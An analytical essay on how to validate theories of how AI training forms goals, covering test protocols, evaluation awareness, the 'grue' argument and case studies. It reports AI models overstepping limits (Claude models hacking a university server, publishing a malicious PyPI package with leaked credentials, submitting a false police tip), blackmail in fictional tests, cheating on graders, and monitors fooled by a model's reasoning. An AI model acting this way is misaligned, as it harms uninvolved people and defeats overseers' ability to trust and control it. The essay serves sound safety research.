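Li and colleagues accept even simple statistical formulas as mechanistic, provided they reflect the balance between the opposing currents in a heart cell, but would not accept a program that blindly searched a large number of measurements for whatever correlates with risk. They also want models to predict the results of experiments on intermediate steps, such as how a channel's current changes in the moments after a drug arrives, because two models can predict risk equally well but differ on these results. A goal-formation model could likewise predict when a tendency will appear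 during training and which examples will strengthen it.

Uncertainty in a model's inputs makes its results uncertain, so modellers should represent each measurement as a range of plausible values, carry that range through the calculation, and report the spread of results. In AI, part of the spread comes from small tests. Many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than 10. If a system misbehaves on 10% of 50 questions, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, it is about 2 points.

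Chance during training can also make a prediction ambiguous. A prediction that a pipeline leads to cheating 50% of the time could mean that every resulting system cheats on half its tasks, or that half the systems always cheat and the rest never do. A developer would want to know which, because in the second case a clean test run on one system is little evidence about the next system from the same pipeline.

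### A hypothetical protocol

Suppose a team has a goal-formation model for medium-sized language models that learn to write software. The test situations are unlike the training tasks, and in each one a system can satisfy its grader or the user, but not both. The endpoint is the share of these situations in which the system satisfies the grader.

An independent group designs 60 training pipelines that differ in their base models, data, order of stages and flaws in the grader. It assigns 24 to calibration and 36 to validation, with both sets covering the same range of variation. Because chance affects how training turns out, the group trains three systems with each pipeline, 180 in all.

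The team uses the 24 calibration pipelines to adjust the goal-formation model's constants, then freezes the model by publishing a time-stamped file with the equations, constants, code and scoring method. Before it starts training on any of the other 36 pipelines, the team registers a predicted share for each one and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

A correlation might be enough to predict the share, so for 12 of the validation pipelines the group also trains altered versions. It might remove the tasks on which cheating fools the grader, or reverse two stages. The team has to predict how much each change will raise or lower the share. It also has to name a structure inside the network beforehand and predict what will happen when the group suppresses it. If the tendency to please the grader depends on that structure, suppressing it should weaken the tendency by about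 the predicted amount and leave the system's programming skill intact. Suppressing a randomly chosen structure of the same size should have much less effect.

The team should also apply its internal measurements to untrained networks as a control. If the method finds a goal in one of them, the method is at fault. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity, because standard software makes thousands of comparisons and some show an effect by chance. Gupta and colleagues compare this to the spurious explanations that interpretability can produce for random networks.

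A model given harmless but unusual training is a better control for behaviour than an untrained network, which is too easy a comparison because it writes gibberish. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers to later questions counted as misaligned. After training on toilet humour, the figure was 4.52%. So if a model trained with a flawed grader gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, the flaw might not be the cause.

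The group also sets the pass marks before training starts. It might require the 90% ranges to contain the true value for at least 29 of the 36 pipelines, which a team with well-calibrated ranges would achieve about 98% of the time. It might require the right direction of change for at least 10 of the 12 altered pipelines, which random guessing would achieve about 2% of the time. The third pass mark should be a comparison with simpler methods.

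### Simple rivals

Simple baselines for a goal-formation model include predicting the average of the calibration pipelines every time, assuming that the goal will match the reward, and copying the result of the most similar earlier pipeline. A stronger baseline is an AI system that reads the description of each pipeline and estimates the outcome. Such a system may have been trained on thousands of papers about AI training, and it is easy to query.

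The table uses invented results from four pipelines to show why the choice of rival matters. The last row gives the mean squared error (lower is better), calculated with shares as decimals.

| Pipeline | Observed share | Goal-formation model | Calibration average | AI forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 45% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 45% | 45% | 80% |
| 4 | 10% | 25% | 45% | 20% |
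| Average squared error | | 0.019 | 0.10 | 0.018 |

The goal-formation model removes 81% of the error compared with the calibration average, but the AI forecaster does slightly better without any theory. In a similar comparison in the maze study, a method that ignored the order of training came close to matching the full one.

If the AI forecaster outperformed the mechanistic model on all 36 pipelines, a developer could reasonably use its forecasts for familiar kinds of training. The case for a mechanistic model would then rest on the altered pipelines and on cases far from the calibration data, where a forecaster that relies on precedent has less relevant evidence. The comparison is fair only if the forecaster cannot have seen the results, which freezing everything before training ensures. Using several forecasters from different developers would also be sensible, since the effect of each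 forecaster's own training on its goals is uncertain.

### Planted and natural goals

Researchers like to test their methods on model organisms because they know which goals they planted. Planted goals are useful for checking methods that measure goals, but they test a theory of goal formation only weakly. If the training documents describe an objective and the fine-tuning rewards it, anyone who reads the data can predict the result.

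Planted goals may also differ from natural ones in ways that make a detection method look better than it is. Researchers usually plant a goal late in training, using a concentrated set of examples on one theme, and keep training until the goal is strong. A natural goal could emerge from many small influences throughout training, and might be weak, mixed with other goals or limited to certain contexts. Later audits of planted behaviours hint at this problem, because even the choice to plant them with documents or demonstrations affected how easily investigators could expose them.

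A compromise is to create the conditions for a goal without choosing it. The CoinRun team did this by always putting the coin at the right, and Redwood Research did it by giving models tests they could edit. In both cases the researchers knew which goals were possible but let training produce one. Højmark and colleagues set a precedent for combining this approach with planted goals when they checked the grader gap on both Redwood's models and their own planted organisms.

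No one knows for certain what a system's natural goals are, so researchers would have to take several independent measurements and see whether they agree. The heart modellers had a milder version of this problem. Torsade is very rare, and patients' other illnesses and medicines confound the data, so different groups of experts sometimes put the same drug in contradictory risk classes. Li and colleagues recommend building a larger list of drugs whose risks experts agree on. AI researchers would need a similar list of systems, with enough evidence about each one's goals to persuade people who disagree about the theory.

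### From small models to frontier models

The hypothetical protocol needs 180 training runs, plus 36 for the altered pipelines. That is feasible for small and medium-sized models but not for frontier models, so results from the smaller models would have to carry over to frontier ones. Some relationships do hold across model sizes. For example, the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant. But training on insecure code made GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned and hardly affected weaker models, so someone who had calibrated a theory on the weaker models would have predicted that such training was safe.

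An estimated constant can also change from one version of a model to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with or without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced the cheating rate from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but an estimate of the line's effect based on Fable 5.1 would have been badly wrong for Fable 5.2.

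The protocol can test transfer to larger models directly if the group splits the pipelines by size. The group might calibrate on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, then predict the goals of models with 10 billion and 30 billion. Success would justify some confidence in predictions for another increase in size of the same proportions. It would justify much less confidence if the increase were a hundredfold, or if the larger system had an ability the smaller ones lacked, such as recognising its grader.

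Researchers would eventually have to test the goal-formation model on frontier systems, and there are few of those. Suppose the test is only to predict which of two goals will be stronger in each system. With five frontier runs, random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time. Five correct predictions would therefore be about as convincing as at least 12 correct out of 16, which guessing achieves about 4% of the time. But a single mistake in the five-run test would leave the result inconclusive, because guessing gets at least four right about 19% of the time.

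Climate scientists have only one Earth, and they cope by predicting many quantities over many years. AI researchers could similarly predict 50 behaviours of a single frontier system at several checkpoints. These predictions would not count as 50 separate tests, because an error about one behaviour tends to go with errors about others. If the errors have an average correlation of 0.2, the number of independent tests is roughly

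50 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 4.6

A hundred behaviours would raise this only to 4.8. More behaviours from the same system soon add little, and a large increase requires another training run.

Each training run can also serve as a hidden test only once. Li and colleagues point out that the data for all 28 of their drugs are now public, so future modellers cannot use them to repeat the original strict test. They propose keeping the risk levels of a new list of drugs secret. For AI, a developer could describe its next pipeline to the modellers in confidence and lodge their predictions with an outside auditor before training. This would also give the modellers information about frontier models that is usually kept from outsiders, though they would have to trust the developer's description.

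### Systems that suspect a test

Unlike heart cells, AI systems often behave differently when a regulator is watching. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reported AISI's finding that in 96% of episodes in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

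The figure needs careful reading because a system can consider whether a situation is a test without concluding that it is one, and neither has to change what the system does. cheema uses the term evaluation invariance for the degree to which a system behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for this consistency. A fully invariant system could suspect a test 100% of the time and the results would still be trustworthy.

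When behaviour does change, it can improve or worsen. A system may behave well because people are checking, or badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation harm nobody (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar decisions during real use. The tests examined how agents responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests.

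To find out why, Hsu and Arnesen then told the agents that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose of the test raised their success substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered it. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use. This may be compatible with Fable 5.2's fall from 34% to 7%, since the added line said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which reveals much about its purpose.

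A system's suspicion that it is being tested is also a poor reason to discount its bad behaviour. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the system's reasoning mentions a simulation.

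Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often on being tested that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

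A goal-formation model could pass every test by predicting only how systems behave in tests. To prevent this, the endpoint would include the system's beliefs about whether it is being tested. Researchers would register one prediction for a system that believes it is being tested and another for a system that believes it is not, then produce each belief as well as they could. They could alter the prompt, train on synthetic documents as Højmark and colleagues did, or use steering to suppress the system's representation of a test. Records of real use, like those that Hsu and Arnesen examined, would provide a further check. None of these methods guarantees that the system holds the intended belief, but similar results from all of them would be hard to attribute to test awareness.

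### Whether finite evidence can settle a goal

In the Scientific American opinion article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that no protocol can succeed. He compares two functions that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie to achieve its goals. Every observation before that date fits both functions, so no test before then could have distinguished them. The date has passed without such a takeover, but the same argument applies to any later date.

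Arvan extends the argument to interpretability, because what researchers learn from a network's internals also comes from a tiny sample of the situations it could face, and no system has been observed with power over humanity. Since infinitely many harmful functions fit any set of results, he concludes that safety testing can at best create an illusion of safety. He recommends treating AI systems the way societies treat people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad.

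The logical point is correct, but it applies to all of science. The evidence that gravity weakens with the square of distance fits equally well with a law that holds until 2030 and then changes. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point with an invented colour, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. Philosophers still disagree about why people are entitled to expect green emeralds, but they do not treat the problem as a reason to reject the findings of mineralogy.

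The number of rival functions also does not show how likely they are. Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident that a system is always honest. The observer gives a probability of 25% to honesty that ends after one test, 12.5% to honesty that ends after two, and so on, halving each time. After ten honest results, infinitely many of these rivals still fit the evidence, but their combined probability has dropped from 50% to about 0.2%. Concluding that misalignment is likely would require knowing how strongly training favours the rivals.

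Arvan's alternative also depends on induction. Deterrence works only if the system responds to the threat of punishment, and people could learn whether it does only from a finite number of cases. If finite evidence can never justify trust in an AI's goals, it also cannot justify trust that the police will deter the AI.

AI researchers have one advantage over physicists, which is that the weights of a finished network, together with the program that runs it, determine the probability of every possible output for every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments and an input limit of a million fragments, there are 10 to the power of 5,000,000 full-length inputs. Checking them all would take an impossible amount of computation, but a good enough proof or explanation might cover whole classes of inputs at once, as a proof about all even numbers does.

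In other respects the AI case is harder. A law of gravity that stopped holding in a certain year would require strange new physics, because planets can't detect the date. A language model can detect a date, a user's name or that it has more access than usual, and researchers have repeatedly trained networks to behave differently in response to such cues. Conditional goals, unlike grue emeralds, are therefore a practical possibility.

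Repeated tests also do nothing to rule out a dangerous goal that affects behavior only under conditions absent from the tests. If an observer thinks a system is ten times as likely to be always honest as to be honest except when it has great power, a million honest answers from the system without power leave those odds unchanged. If these are the only two possibilities, the chance of the dangerous goal is still about 9%.

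The starting odds therefore matter a lot, and they depend on what training tends to produce. Physicists prefer simple laws partly because such laws have worked well for centuries. Much less is known about which solutions training favors, and singular learning theory suggests that this can change with the amount of data. A goal-formation model could supply the odds if it had been validated on conditional goals as well as simple ones. Researchers could test it on conditional goals in small systems by withholding a condition throughout training, registering a prediction of what the system will do when the condition occurs, and then letting it occur, for example by giving a maze agent a key it has never held before. The same test would not be safe on a frontier system if the condition were having power over humanity.

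## Explaining an AI failure without such a model

AI systems already misbehave, and developers have to explain why without a validated model of how these systems form goals. According to one argument, nobody can yet tell whether a particular failure came from a learned goal. The same act could also result from a mistake or a badly designed test, and on this argument only a validated model could distinguish these causes.

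### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed four kinds of unintended action by Claude models on real websites. The models exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that a token or fee was meant to protect, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool.

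One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account at length. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July it reached a page with a tip form for an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

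The tip went to a spam folder, and nobody at the police department or Anthropic knew about it until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms.

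At least four explanations fit these facts, and each has different implications for other situations.

| Explanation | What fits it in this case | What it predicts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A goal of finishing the task | The model invented a sighting to fill in the form | It will invent information for other forms, and try another route if someone blocks the first |
| A belief that the setting was simulated | The job was to perform "example" tasks | A clear statement that police officers read the tips will stop it |
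| A misread instruction | The rules banned destructive submissions but did not mention forms | A rule that mentions forms will stop it |
| A fault in the test set-up | The test sent the model to random live pages | Other models will do much the same in this test, and this model will rarely do it outside the test |

The details of the tip do little to narrow down these explanations. The empty contact fields might suggest that the model was not seriously posing as a witness, but it would have left them empty whatever its motive because it was banned from entering personal data. The reference to a description that doesn't exist looks like stock phrasing, which fits filler text, although a careless liar might use the same phrase.

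Anthropic concluded that the model appeared to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but said further analysis might change its view. The conclusion is plausible given the wording of the task, but it does not settle whether the model would have held back if it had considered who might read the tip.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours it disclosed to "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the company's definition: if a restriction prevents Claude from finishing a task, it finds a way past the restriction rather than giving up. Novaknown also applies this explanation to the tip, but it fits poorly there because no restriction blocked the model. It fits much better in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, which could not reach a university-hosted tool that it needed for a scientific analysis.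 The model found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. Even here, "persistence" describes a pattern of behaviour, much as "sleep-inducing" describes what opium does. It helps to explain the case only if it also predicts when the model will stop.

Similar acts can also have different causes. In another test, Claude had to fill in forms and stop before the final step, but it submitted several of them because it wrongly expected a further confirmation page. Repetition would not distinguish such a mistake from a goal, since either can produce the same act repeatedly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests sent 20 visa applications through a US government website, one in May and 19 in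 August. With that many submissions, the cause was probably more stable than bad luck, but the count is not enough to identify it.

### What reruns can establish

The main objection to the argument is that people often establish causes without knowing a mechanism, as doctors did with thalidomide. AI developers also have an advantage over doctors and climate scientists because they can return a model to the moment before it acted, change one thing and run it again as often as they like. Doctors can't repeat a patient's pregnancy without the drug, and climate scientists have to simulate a world without emissions to attribute a heatwave to them.

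Anthropic used reruns to investigate a more serious group of incidents, assessed in September 2026. In four cases, Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, it kept describing the internet as a simulation.

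In July, Anthropic largely accepted that reasoning and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. An automated monitor would have made a similar error, because it judged from the reasoning that the model was doing no real harm.

Ignorance was a poor explanation. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps. It could read the evidence correctly but mostly did not do so during the task.

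The researchers then restarted the model just before it committed to the PyPI plan and edited what it had seen. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model noted that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. If it had always stopped after noting this, it would have gone ahead in at most 12% of those runs, but it went ahead in about 45%, roughly as often as without the added signs. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the target was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its belief about the setting therefore affected its behavior, but apparently it stopped only when it had almost no room for doubt.

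Another experiment added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. A fixed goal of finishing the task at any cost should override even a recent reminder, so the result does not fit that explanation well. A simple misunderstanding of the scope would not explain why the effect faded so quickly. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a course of action partly because it has already started.

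Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack, since the company shared a name with the fictional target. It went ahead much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The reruns separated a mistake about permission from a readiness to continue despite doubt, without any theory of how either model acquired its goals. A model of how goals form is therefore not the only way to separate such causes.

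Reruns have their own weaknesses. They begin partway through a transcript, so the model may be continuing harmful behaviour already in it. Another AI model has to simulate the outside world's responses, and AI graders classify most of the results. For these reasons, Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute percentages.

Reruns can also show that the original outcome was a matter of luck. An internal research model stopped its attack after realising that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs of AISI's test, or 21%. If each run independently has a 21% chance of such actions, ten runs in a row would be free of them about 10% of the time, so a small set of tests can easily miss a tendency of this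 size.

### One act and the disposition behind it

A glass breaks because someone knocks it off a table, but also because it is fragile. The knock is the cause of the accident, and fragility is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under the right conditions. Disputes about AI failures often confuse the two. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* attributes the September incidents to the accidental internet connection and rejects the idea that a model decided to break out. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The connection explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them.

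AISI had deliberately enabled internet access in its test, so an accidental connection cannot explain why the same model still acted against real people and organisations. However, the assigned task was a cyberattack on a simulated target, and the model's usual safeguards were off, so the test provides little evidence about ordinary use.

Researchers can measure a disposition by putting copies of a model in many versions of a situation, just as a manufacturer might drop a hundred identical glasses. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI case in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their rate in a real environment could be much lower, or they could be as likely as Mythos 5 to reason their way to the false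 conclusion that a real environment is simulated.

For many purposes, a measured disposition is enough to say that a learned goal contributed to a failure. Reruns can provide the varied situations needed to detect such a goal. Mythos 5 tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one, all to register an account for the upload. This flexibility is good evidence that it had a goal of completing the exercise. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task, but a goal that affected behavior only in conditions absent from the reruns would be harder to rule out.

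Showing that a system has a disposition does not explain where the disposition came from. A factory's glasses might be fragile because it cools them too fast, but dropping more of them would not reveal this. Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning about evidence, and found no single root cause. The bias appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training continued, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment training reduced the bias on a new test.

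That last result comes from changing the training itself, which goes further than rerunning a finished model. It shows that developers can reduce the bias, but a remedy does not identify the original cause. The same caution applies to the blackmail that Claude models committed in earlier fictional tests. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The success of training on stories about well-behaved AIs fits this account. A direct test would be to repeat pretraining without the suspect text. This would have to be done several times to allow for chance, which would be extremely expensive for a frontier model.

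A goal-formation model could predict the result of that experiment before anyone ran it, and could also predict whether the next model is likely to have the same disposition. Developers can sometimes prevent harm without knowing this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. It would work the same way whether the attempt came from a goal, a false belief or momentum. But this kind of classifier blocks only the actions its designers thought to look for.

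### What a failure implies about future systems

Without a validated model of learned goals, people can draw very different conclusions from the same incidents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, treat present failures as warnings. They think training gives AI systems preferences that are practically impossible to predict and very unlikely to match human ones. Their evidence includes Claude's blackmail, another Claude model's cheating on programming tasks, and an update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering. They say such cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts.

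Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that this theory cannot be tested. They ask only for falsifiable predictions about systems that precede superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour as support for the theory but give good behaviour little weight, because developers train models to appear friendly. Barnett et al. reply that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

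They are right that no observation can support a theory that is compatible with every observation. The comparison with a colleague is weaker, because people know a great deal about what other people tend to want, which makes the poisoning plot unlikely before anyone inspects the cookies. For AI systems, the equivalent knowledge would have to come from something like a model of goal formation.

Barnett and colleagues say that the behaviours on the list are distinctly human, so a theory of "human drives" explains them better, and that developers broadly get what they train for. In their example, a person raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will predictably come to agree. But humans lie to the police and also help strangers, so "human drives" can explain almost any result after the fact, just as "alien drives" can. The CoinRun agent is a small counterexample to the claim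 about training.

The two sides also disagree about what the rarity of failures means. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely see such behaviour. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts seems to support them, since it found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look, and few would have combined that access with an instruction to attack something. AISI's test combined the two, and about one run in five went wrong. A low overall rate may mean that a disposition is weak or that the conditions for it seldom arise, and the second is less reassuring if future systems will meet those conditions more often.

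One reader of the essay replied that some dangerous behaviours might not appear until models are very capable, so it is unreasonable to demand evidence of them now. That could be true, and a valid argument about future systems deserves attention even without an experiment. But such arguments usually assume things about what training tends to produce, and researchers can test many of those assumptions on current systems. Anthropic's alignment researchers use case studies of misbehaving agents in roughly this way, as examples that let developers measure similar failures elsewhere.

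Claims about hidden goals are therefore testable when they specify what a system will do under untested conditions. Someone who thinks the Philadelphia tip reflects a general indifference to truth could predict that Haiku 4.5 will also invent facts on insurance claims and medical forms, even after a warning that people will act on what it writes. A person who accepts Anthropic's explanation could predict that the warning will stop Haiku 4.5 from inventing facts. Researchers could check both predictions on offline copies of the forms.
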